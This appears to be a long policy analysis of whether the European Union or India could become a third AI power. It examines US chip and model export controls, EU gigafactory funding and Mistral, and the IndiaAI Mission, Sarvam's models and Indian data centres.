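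Commercial dependence did not prevent the order, though it may have ended the order sooner. It is hard to tell how much of the pressure to reverse it came from abroad, because Anthropic's American customers lost Fable too. That was partly an unintended result of how the service worked. If developers learn to check nationality, the government could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans, and would face much less pressure at home to reverse the decision. The staged return of Mythos, which began with American organisations, was already a step in that direction.

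Still, the damage in June was limited because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept running, and the order did not cover chips. A country that used several suppliers could have got through those weeks without much trouble. The episode is therefore better evidence for Leicht's advice to keep a fallback than for the claim that nobody should use American models. But a country that depends on an American model fails the independence test even if Washington never cuts it off again.

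### Other suppliers

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, makes the best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips, the Ascend series. The US government has tried to discourage other countries from using it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that new Commerce guidance treated the use of Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation of American export controls. The announcement on BIS's website is milder and describes the guidance only as alerting industry to the risks of using the chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list the penalties as fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges, which could leave a company unable to buy American technology. A country that bought from Huawei in case Washington cut off its access to American chips might therefore put its Nvidia supply at risk.

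China also seems to have few chips to spare, since its own firms rely heavily on smuggled chips and on data centres abroad. It is therefore unlikely to export enough to supply a third power. If it did, the buyer would depend on Beijing for its next generation of chips, and would be no more independent than if it depended on Washington.

A candidate could instead design its own chips. That would free it from Nvidia's prices and waiting lists, but it would still need a factory to make them, usually in Taiwan for the most advanced chips. American controls apply to any chip above certain performance levels, whoever designed it. BIS (2026) requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is subject to those controls unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer.

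The November 2026 rule tightened these controls. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a factory now needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if BIS has neither approved nor authorised their designer. Designers from Taiwan and two groups of countries that BIS trusts can qualify as authorised. Despite Israel's close ties to the United States, Israeli designers cannot, and need individual approval from BIS. Designers from the Gulf presumably do too. A European or Japanese firm has a better chance of qualifying, but it would still have to meet Washington's terms to get its own chips from a Taiwanese factory.

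## The European Union

On paper, the European Union (EU) is the strongest single candidate. Its economy produces about €17 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of American output. Most of Lind's past great powers had less than half of the leader's output. The EU's 27 members share a single market, and after the pandemic they borrowed hundreds of billions of euros together. Matching China also looks affordable. China's four big technology firms were likely to spend $102 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, about half a percent of the EU's annual output.

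Before a summit in Paris in December 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, listed Europe's assets, including researchers, leading industrial companies, low-carbon electricity and large savings, according to Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). He counted 466 European technology companies worth more than $1 billion, up from 41 in 2017. Venture capital for European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, according to Warso's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026). Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress argued that European industry also has data that nobody else has, on a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026).

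Most of this is latent power, and so far the EU has turned little of it into chips and models.

### The €200 billion

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced InvestAI, a programme meant to raise €200 billion. Of this, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", large data centres for training advanced models, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission planned five of them, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, according to TechTarget's *The €200B gamble*.

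Very little of the €200 billion was new public money. Warso traces €50 billion of it to existing EU programmes, probably topped up by member states. Private investors such as Blackstone and KKR pledged the other €150 billion over five years. They made their pledge conditional on European policy, although TechTarget calls the money "committed". Warso suspects that much of it would have gone into European AI anyway.

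Planned public funding for the gigafactories has also shrunk. The Commission first wanted to invest €20 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. It now offers up to €10 billion, including the member states' share, and hopes private investors will contribute at least €20 billion. The number of sites has risen from five to as many as seven.

Even the €10 billion will mostly come later. The EU would contribute at most €500 million to each of four smaller projects and €1 billion to each of three larger ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. That makes €5 billion, which member states have to match. But the EU would pay only €1 billion of its share in the first phase. Most of the public money comes from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories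 Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers.

By early December 2026 the EU had not chosen any gigafactory sites, so none had public funding or was under construction as a gigafactory. The Commission had planned to open the formal competition in December 2025 but did not open it until 30 July 2026. Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, it had received no bids, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, and then to 4 February 2027 for the smaller projects. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some member states needed more time to get the money through their national budgets. The larger projects have until 30 December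 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of early bids does not prove a lack of interest. An informal call in 2025 drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. The delays come from public authorities. In March 2026 the industry group EAIF (2026) warned that member states would struggle to commit large sums within the deadlines. If the Commission signs contracts in spring 2027 and builders take the full 18 months allowed, the first gigafactory will open in late 2028.

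In the meantime, the EU has built something smaller, a network of 19 "AI factories". These are mostly public supercomputers with support staff for researchers and small companies. The first seven cost €1.5 billion in EU and national money, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*.

| Stage, early December 2026 | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
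| Announced under InvestAI (Warso) | €50bn, from existing programmes | €150bn over five years, conditional |
| On offer for gigafactories (El Derecho) | up to €10bn | at least €20bn hoped for |
| Awarded to gigafactories | none | none |
| Committed to the first seven AI factories (Data Center Dynamics) | €1.5bn | – |

### How large a gigafactory would be

The competition rules set minimum project sizes relative to the EU's most powerful AI factory. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that smaller projects must have as many advanced chips as that site in their first phase and three times as many in their second. Larger projects must start with about twice as many chips as that site and grow to at least four times as many.

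A site with 100,000 chips would be a big step for Europe but still small next to American projects. The French developer Mistral is installing 13,800 Nvidia chips in a 44-megawatt data centre near Paris, so 100,000 such chips would need roughly 320 megawatts. If the whole €30 billion arrives and is split evenly among seven sites, each would get a little over €4 billion, or about $5 billion. Stargate, the American data-centre programme, has a stated budget of $500 billion across its sites, about a hundred times as much as one European site would get.

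The EU compares even worse with what companies already spend than with Stargate, whose budget is also an announcement. The Commission hopes to raise €30 billion in total for its gigafactories. The five largest American spenders would spend the equivalent in about two and a half weeks at their projected rate for 2026. American cloud companies invest about €10 billion a quarter in data centres in Europe alone, according to TelecomTV's *Europe’s sovereign cloud cheerleaders have their work cut out*, which adds up to €30 billion in nine months.

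### Investors, permits and electricity

Leicht, who spoke on the same panel as Adamson, attributed the gap largely to finance. American companies make huge bets that some would call speculative, while European projects rely more on public money and cautious investors. The gigafactories fit this explanation, because companies have to wait for up to 18 national governments to find their share of the funding before they know what they can build.

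European companies have announced more than €45 billion in investments of their own, according to the consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2026). These include €20 billion from the software company SAP, €11 billion from the Schwarz Group for a data centre in Germany and €8.5 billion from Nebius for an AI data centre in Finland. The total exceeds the gigafactory plan, though these investments have also only been announced, and not all of the money is for AI.

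Money does not help until a site has a permit and a grid connection. France has reserved 25 gigawatts of electrical capacity for data centres, Macron wrote, but had only 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. He presented the reservation as a success, and it does show that France has electricity to offer, which many places lack. But the reserved electricity adds no computing power until the data centres are built.

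The EU has about 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds. The Commission wants to at least triple this by 2035, at a cost of around €300 billion, according to the Belfer Center (2026) at Harvard. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, argues that faster permits, a larger grid and deeper capital markets would do more for European AI than rules about who may supply it. Electricity generally costs industry more in Europe than in the United States, and AI data centres use a great deal of it around the clock. France is better placed than most of its neighbours because of its nuclear plants.

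### Mistral

Mistral is the EU's only developer near the frontier. In 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round with a European growth fund and the investor PSG Equity. The Dutch machine maker ASML led the previous round. Mistral expects annual recurring revenue of more than $1 billion this year, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*.

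Mistral is a great success by European standards, but investors value Anthropic at about forty times as much. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* reports valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI.

Mistral is also building its own data centres, which few developers of its size do. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* reports that the company borrowed €723 million from seven banks for the site near Paris, which was due to open in the second half of 2026, and is planning a $1.2 billion campus in Sweden. Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027, enough for roughly 63,000 chips like those near Paris.

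Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the new money would give it an amount of compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". This may be true of individual labs, because many companies share China's chips and export controls have kept each of them short of chips. But Mistral would then match only one Chinese lab, and China has several. Mensch also told CNBC that the compute Mistral owns would grow "around 100%" in five years. He probably meant that Mistral would own all the compute it uses, since he had just said that it planned to rely fully on its own capacity. A literal doubling would be far slower than the growth of world compute, which would increase almost 400-fold over the same period at its recent pace.

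Money and chips will help Europe catch up only if the models get better. The outside estimates that put Mistral below California's threshold stop in July 2026, so they don't cover Large 4, the new model it previewed in October. Around the time of the funding round, Mensch promised that Mistral's forthcoming models would be "very competitive", which is a weaker claim than saying they would match the leaders.

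He has a better argument for why Mistral should train models at all when good Chinese ones are free to download. He says customers want to know that they will have a better model in a year, and Mistral can only promise this if it trains its own. This is a sound argument for independence even if Mistral's models are somewhat behind.

Europe has few other developers. Germany's best-known, Aleph Alpha, merged in April 2026 with Canada's Cohere, whose models also fell short of the threshold. The merged company could help a coalition that includes Canada, but it does not give the EU a second frontier developer of its own.

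### A public laboratory

France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025. It was to be a non-profit laboratory with public and private funding and the support of 30 leading researchers, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations article *Capability club*. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that supported the project, described it in *Frontier AI initiative* as the best-funded non-profit AI effort in the world and expected it to launch in early 2026.

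On 2 December 2026 seven countries, including France and Germany, launched a laboratory of much the same design, called the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners account for €800 million over five years, in cash, computing time and engineering help. AMD, an American chip company, is a founding partner. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year.

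A chip that never stops provides 8,760 hours a year, so 100 million hours is a year's work for about 11,400 chips, fewer than Mistral will have at its site near Paris. The governments have not said whether researchers could use enough of the chips at once for a big training run. CFG itself cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. The new laboratory has about €160 million a year from its private partners, some of it in kind.

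Its founders, however, want to work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science instead of copying the American laboratories. A €125 million German programme, Next Frontier AI, is based on the same reasoning. Its manager, Jano Costard, says in Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi* that Europe cannot compete with today's Anthropic and has to invent a different kind of AI.

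This is probably the best use of small sums, because a few researchers with a new idea can sometimes achieve more than a second-rate copy of an existing laboratory. But it is a bet that the current approach will stop improving or that Europeans will find a better one, which American and Chinese laboratories are also looking for. ECFR favours the bet but concedes that turning a cheaper method into a product would need large amounts of compute. If the idea works, the laboratories with the most chips could adopt it fastest.

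### Who could cut Europe off

The EU makes almost none of the AI chips it would need. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that Europe "unfortunately" cannot yet develop and produce them, so it plans to buy them abroad. Orru reports in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026* that she named Nvidia as the industry leader. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the gigafactories. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) puts European imports of such chips from the United States at $40 billion and notes that Europe does not allow their re-export to China. The US government could therefore block replacement chips for the gigafactories, which the Commission calls sovereign.

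Europe's position in cloud computing is not much better. Meyers (2026) writes in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 percent of the European market, while European providers' share has fallen from nearly 30 percent in 2017 to about half that.

The Commission responded with a Technological Sovereignty Package in early June 2026, days before Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The package consists of two proposed laws, one on cloud and AI and one on chips, and two strategy papers. Parliament and the member states can still change the proposed laws.

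Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, governments would have to sort their uses of cloud computing by sensitivity. For routine uses, a provider would only have to keep the data in the EU. As sensitivity rises, the provider would have to show more independence from foreign states, and some contracts would be open only to European providers. The Commission expects this to exclude foreign providers from 1 to 10 percent of government cloud contracts.

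The law would therefore protect only a very small part of the market. A provider can use American chips even for the most sensitive work, because the Commission found in an earlier tender that no European company could do without foreign-controlled hardware. Meyers also finds it unclear how the rules would apply to AI models. Nothing in the package would have kept Anthropic's models running in Europe in June. The package might protect a ministry's files from an American order, which is useful, but it would not make Europe an AI power.

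The Chinese academic Huang Ping draws a harsher conclusion, arguing that European technological sovereignty may prove an "illusion" in a world where the United States and China dominate AI (Wang, 2026, *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*). He also urges Beijing to use unease about Donald Trump to make Chinese products "indispensable" to middle powers. That advice only makes sense if Europeans will depend on somebody, so he has a reason to call their alternative hopeless. But his description of the present state of chips and cloud computing is close to what Virkkunen and Meyers say.

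### The price of independence

The best-known estimate of the cost of ending this dependence comes from *Digital Sovereignty* (Lundblad, 2025), a paper from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington. Lundblad estimates that matching the big American companies in cloud computing and AI would cost €500 billion ($582 billion) or more over ten years. He puts the cost of full technological independence, including chips, software and lost growth, at €3.6 trillion, which he calls prohibitive.

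Lundblad calls his method a Fermi approximation, which means multiplying rough guesses to get the order of magnitude. For cloud and AI, he looks at what American companies spend and picks a round number. As a check, he notes that Amazon's cloud business alone invested about €70 billion in 2024. He allows for a 40 percent error either way, giving a range of €300 billion to €700 billion. His arithmetic is also loose elsewhere, since his two items for chip factories and their suppliers add up to €608 billion but he counts them as €680 billion. Nearly half of the €3.6 trillion is growth that he assumes Europe would lose while it catches up.

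Before joining CEPA, Lundblad led public policy work at Google DeepMind, which would lose business if Europe followed the course he advises against. But his figure for cloud and AI is, if anything, too low. Spread over ten years, it would no longer match the spending of the five largest American investors, who will invest more than $582 billion in 2026 alone. The money would also buy less than it seems to, because the target in the appendix is about a fifth of the market, not complete self-sufficiency.

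The EU could afford €500 billion over ten years, and several times that, if it wanted independence badly enough. That sum is €50 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of the EU's output. But the EU has proposed much less. The Commission's planned Competitiveness Fund would have about €55 billion for all digital technology, according to CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025), and member states may still reduce that amount.

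A newer dispute is about the cost of the cloud law alone. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that the think tank ECIPE estimates the cost at €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study. TechCentral.ie's *The price of our digital sovereignty* points out that ECIPE's scenarios run from €35.6 billion to €233 billion and put no value on security or autonomy, which are the reasons for the law. The study therefore cannot show that the law's costs outweigh its benefits.

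### Regulation as power or brake

Some Europeans think the EU's laws already give it a form of AI power. Companies want to sell to its large market, so they adapt to its rules, and other countries may copy those rules. TechTarget describes the EU's AI Act as making Europe the global standard-setter for trustworthy AI. The best evidence in cloud computing is that the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell "sovereign" services in Europe, which keep data in the region and sometimes put a local partner in control. They probably would not have created these services without pressure from European governments and customers.

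But these services also show that such pressure achieves little against Washington. Although European rules can change what Amazon offers, they can't release it from American law, which still lets the authorities demand data from American companies, wherever the companies store it.

The evidence on whether other countries will copy the EU is also mixed. ECFR wants the EU to lead a club of middle powers, but advises it to start by building AI and leave regulation for later, because most of the other countries aren't interested in regulating it. It cites Japan and India as countries with a lighter approach.

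Critics say the rules slow AI development. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance called them "overly precautionary". The private investors behind the €150 billion pledge wanted the rules changed as a condition of investing. Meyers warns that requirements to buy European could also hurt European firms by making them use worse tools. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* adds that protected suppliers may never become competitive.

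These are reasonable worries about particular rules, but they do not show that the AI Act is why Europe has no frontier developer. Mistral works under the same law and has just raised a record sum. Finance explains more of the gap in compute than the Act does, and Meyers puts more emphasis on shallow capital markets and rigid labour rules. The EU's own procedures are the clearest source of delay. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a Czech bid for a gigafactory, told Lupa.cz that Europe needed to invest massively and not wait for "more and more papers".

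### Does the EU pass?

The EU fails the capability test. It probably has about half of China's share of AI compute, and American companies own part of the compute located in the EU. World compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so the EU would have to expand its own more than fourfold every year to go from 5 percent of the world total to 10 percent in three years.

The gigafactories will not give the EU enough computing power to become a third AI power. If all seven are running at the start of 2029 with 100,000 chips each, and each chip does the work of five H100s, both generous assumptions, they would provide 3.5 million H100 equivalents. That would be less than 1 percent of the world total if growth continues at its recent pace, and about 3 percent if world compute only doubles each year. Private investment matters more, but European companies would have to spend several times what they have announced.

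The EU also fails the independence test, though it depends on the United States less for models than for chips. If the United States stopped all sales to the EU, Europeans could still run Mistral's open-weight models on computers they own. But they could not replace or add to those computers for long, so their AI would fall behind. ASML's monopoly would let the EU threaten retaliation, but it would not supply the missing chips.

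The EU falls short on capability partly by choice, since matching China's spending would cost a fraction of a percent of its income each year. Ending its dependence on foreign chips would take much longer, even with the money. For now, the realistic European goal is the fallback Leicht recommends, which is to have enough European-owned machines to run Mistral's models for governments and essential services during a cutoff.

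## India

The case for India rests mainly on its people. It has the world's largest population, and Indians have taken to AI quickly. ChatGPT has more than 100 million users there, about a tenth of its worldwide total, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Deccan Chronicle reports that India's IT industry is worth about $300 billion and employs around six million people.

India also has experience bringing software to a whole population. Aadhaar gives residents a biometric identity number, and UPI lets them send money instantly between banks by phone. Private companies build services on both systems, so an AI tutor or medical adviser could use them to identify its users and take payments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a proposal by technologists in Bengaluru to apply the same approach to computing power.

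The third argument is political. India stayed out of both blocs in the Cold War and still prefers to deal with all sides, so it has more reason than most countries to want its own AI. In *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026), Rhodium Group doubts that this tradition can survive. It argues that a country cannot stay neutral if it hosts foreign chips, uses foreign models and sells AI services to foreign companies.

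### The IndiaAI Mission

The government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.1 billion) over five years from March 2024. That is roughly a third of what Mistral raised in its last funding round. About $490 million of the budget is for computing power and $210 million for models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

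The ministry has been slow to spend this money. It spent about $2 million in the first year, cut the second year's budget from $215 million to $86 million, and set aside $108 million for the third. Even if it spends all of that, it will have used about 18 percent of the total after three of the five years.

The Mission mostly subsidizes access to chips owned by private companies, which offer them through a government portal. The state pays part of the hourly price, so start-ups and researchers pay about ₹65 (70 cents) per chip per hour. The government's press office, PIB, counted more than 34,000 chips in *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). But suppliers had installed only about half that number by mid-June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The official count passed 45,000 in June 2026. In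 The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*, the Mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, predicted about 100,000 by the end of the year.

Many of these chips seem to be unused. Financial Express cites a report that puts the share at nearly 80 percent. The Mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough to keep about 1,060 chips running for a year. The total probably excludes the companies that train large models, because the computing support for one of them, Soket AI, would buy more than 9.3 million chip-hours at the subsidised price.

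Rhodium blames weak demand. Few Indian start-ups train their own models, and the big IT companies prefer global cloud services because their clients are in many countries. The Mission's suppliers are now likely to offer capacity to foreign customers, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance, says instead that a shortage of compute is the biggest obstacle to Indian AI. He has an interest in saying so, since he plans to sell compute, but he may be partly right, because a large training run needs thousands of connected chips in one place and the Mission's chips belong to about 15 suppliers.

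The Mission chose 12 developers from more than 500 proposals. PIB lists them as Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI, Gan AI, Avaatar AI, BharatGen, Zenteiq, Gen Loop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab. By August 2026 the number of approved model proposals had risen to 20, including eight for small language models.

### Sarvam and BharatGen

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, built the largest of these models so far. In April 2025 the Mission picked it to develop an open model with 120 billion parameters, according to Digital Terminal's *IndiaAI Mission Marks Milestone as National Compute Capacity Surpasses 34,000 GPUs*. Sarvam presented one with 105 billion in February 2026.

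Sarvam AI says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained the model from scratch, without starting from anyone else's weights. It did all the training in India on the Mission's compute, using 12 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), many of them in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The model is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only some of its parameters, about 10 billion, for each token, which makes it cheaper to train and run.

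By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Sarvam's main training run therefore took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is about 140 times higher.

Sarvam, an Indian company, trained the model in India on Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia says that its engineers also helped build the model and that Sarvam used Nvidia's training software, so Sarvam depended on an American supplier for more than hardware.

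The best independent comparison is *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models. The company gave the 105-billion-parameter model 18 points in April 2026. Other open-weight models of roughly similar size did better.

| Model | Developer's country | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
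| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |

Sarvam's model beat GLM-4.5-Air on tasks that involve using tools over several steps. But it completed only 1.5 percent of a set of hard programming tasks, against 20.5 percent for GLM-4.5-Air, and it often gave wrong answers where other models would have declined.

Sarvam itself reports better results. In its tests, the model matched gpt-oss-120B on general knowledge and scored far higher in Indian languages than every other model the company tried. Sarvam designed the language test itself and used Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. It also reports that its model solved 45 percent of the problems on a test of repairing real software, compared with about two-thirds for both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two American models from spring 2025.

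Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam*, the page that tracks the company's models, shows no score on the current version of the index, so they can't be compared directly with today's leaders. But a model that lost to year-old American systems at programming in early 2026 must be well behind the frontier now.

BharatGen, led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, works on a smaller scale. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model, reports that BharatGen's Param2 has 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active. Param2 covers English and India's 22 officially listed languages. The earlier PARAM-1 had 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on Hindi and English text. Such models could help with public services, but they are far too small to compete with the leading models.

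The Mission's newest models are also small or specialised. Soket's EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters. In November, the government launched a speech and text model built by Chariot, formerly Gan AI (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

Sarvam is now working on a trillion-parameter model, again with state support, but money will be a problem. Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push* reports that Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, about a sixteenth of Mistral's. It also reports that the government provided $21 million of Soket's $27 million seed round.

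### Engineers and researchers

Indian colleges produce very many engineers, but most of the industry they join adapts and runs software for clients. Financial Express notes that India is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This is good evidence that India has many people who can use AI, but much weaker evidence that it has people who can train a frontier model. Researchers who can do that have strong reasons to work in California, where the pay is higher and the chips are located.

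In May 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, credited the Mission with encouraging a "reverse brain drain". The Mission had chosen Sarvam only a month earlier, so it was too soon to know whether he was right. There have been a few encouraging cases since then. For example, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that two young Indians educated at Stanford led the work on Chariot's model. A handful of returning researchers could matter a lot to a small laboratory, but these cases do not show that more leading researchers are returning to India than leaving.

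### Who owns the data centres

India had nearly 1,800 megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation by the first half of 2026, up from about 375 in 2020, Mint reports. This total includes data centres of all kinds and is less than a sixth of the EU's capacity. Goel reports in *India's AI data centres may deploy up to 700,000 GPUs* that the bank Avendus Capital expects India to have nearly 5,000 megawatts by 2030. Developers are currently planning or building nearly 1,000 megawatts for AI.

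Investors have promised far more, over $300 billion in the past year by Rhodium's count. The Core, an Indian business site, lists the main American pledges. The sources for the Indian groups' plans are weaker. They are the market-news service Multibagg AI for Reliance and the energy-data firm Enki AI for Adani.

| Investor | Project | Planned capacity or spending | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (US) | Hyderabad and elsewhere | $17.5bn | over four years; one Hyderabad site opened in August 2026 |
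| Google (US), with Adani | Visakhapatnam | about 1,000 MW | under construction |
| Amazon (US) | Mumbai and Hyderabad | $12.7bn | through 2030 |
| Reliance (India) | Jamnagar | 3,000 MW | first 120 MW due in the second half of 2026 |
| Adani (India) | several sites | 5,000 MW | by 2035 |

The Indian plans are larger in megawatts, but a data centre isn't independent just because an Indian company owns the site. Adani is Google's partner in Visakhapatnam, and some of its 5,000 megawatts may be for Google. According to Rhodium's figures in Financial Express, the big cloud companies account for roughly 60 percent of India's data-centre capacity, while sites used only by Indian organisations account for less than 13 percent.

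Indian companies own many of the AI chips in India. Sunil Gupta, who runs the Mumbai company Yotta, said in a CNBC interview republished by Vietnam Star that Yotta owns 60 to 70 percent of the country's GPU capacity. He is promoting his own company, and his figure may not include chips that American cloud companies use for themselves. But it suggests that India could keep some AI running if the Americans withdrew.

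The Indian government has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve the world from Indian data centres, and Abhishek Singh wants India to be "the inferencing capital for the world". This would make India an important host for foreign companies' AI rather than a third AI power.

A wave of data-centre pledges followed the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The summit also launched the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform meant to help countries copy successful uses of AI. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie collection, Singh and colleagues ask whether the platform will become another well-meant international initiative that few people use. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. None of this gave India a source of advanced chips that it controls.

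### Indian chip factories

India has approved 12 semiconductor projects worth more than ₹1.64 trillion (about $18 billion). The largest described in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* is a $10 billion factory that Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat. It will make 50,000 wafers a month using 28- to 110-nanometre processes. Lower numbers mean newer generations with smaller transistors. Nvidia's H100 AI chip belongs to the 4-nanometre generation, several generations after 28.

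A factory of this kind can make good chips for cars, electricity meters and household appliances, but not a competitive AI training chip. At 28 nanometres, far fewer transistors fit on each chip, and each calculation uses much more electricity. A company could try to make up for this by linking many more chips, but it would lose time moving data between them and pay an enormous power bill. Training chips also need stacks of very fast memory mounted next to the processor, which takes a separate manufacturing skill.

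Making 28-nanometre chips would still help India, because its engineers and suppliers need the experience. The government is also funding the design of Indian AI processors, but a modern version would have to be made in a foreign factory, so it could fall under American rules.

### A frontier model or wide adoption

Indians disagree about whether their country should try to build a frontier model. In Akshita Singh's *India's AI compute race*, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY argues that the state should concentrate its subsidised chips on "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much at the frontier. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, says that India needs models suited to its own languages and culture.

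Nishant Sahdev argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that the Mission should spend less on chips and more on data. He writes that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. Many Indian companies have already made a similar choice. Kanishk Agrawal of the IT company Judge Group India told Akshita Singh that his company mostly adapts existing models, because training one from scratch is impractical for many start-ups.

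Sahdev is right that a given level of AI gets cheaper over time, so a country that wants useful AI has good reason to wait and buy it later. But falling prices don't help a country that wants to be a third AI power, because the leaders use the cheaper computing to train bigger models.

The language argument for an Indian frontier model is also getting weaker. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia generated about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, mostly by machine translation from English, to train its open models. Translated text will miss some of what Indians know and how they speak, but foreign companies clearly have the means and motive to serve Indian users.

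Sarvam itself now does both. In November 2026 it launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models, such as China's DeepSeek and Kimi, on computers in India. Critics objected that a company with state support for an Indian model was selling access to Chinese ones. *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026) reports Krishnan's answer that AI companies need revenue and that the government uses some of these services too.

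For most Indians, wide adoption is probably the better use of scarce money. A cheap model that helps a nurse or a farmer in their own language will do more good than a costly one that ranks tenth in the world. The best argument for training Indian models anyway is security. When Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, a ministry running an open-weight model on Indian machines would have been unaffected. But that model could have been Chinese or French, so security is a stronger reason to own chips and keep skilled staff than to try to reach the frontier.

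### India on the two tests

India fails the capability test by a wide margin. Business Standard's *Nexus bets AI's biggest winners will be built beneath the chatbots* reports that India has fewer than 60,000 GPUs in use. Even if each matched an H100, the total would be about 2 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. The unsourced figure of 1.6 percent of world compute would give India more than that, but still far less than China. Avendus expects Indian data centres to install up to 700,000 GPUs over five years, a quarter of the H100 equivalents China may already have.

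India also fails the independence test. In NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, Krishnan says the Mission never relied on Nvidia alone, because it also offers chips from AMD and Google. This protects India if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short, but all three companies are American, and Washington could stop them all from selling to India at once. He also says Washington sees India as a "trusted partner", and so far the US has not put India on its licence list for chips. That trust is valuable, but India can't count on it in a dispute with Washington.

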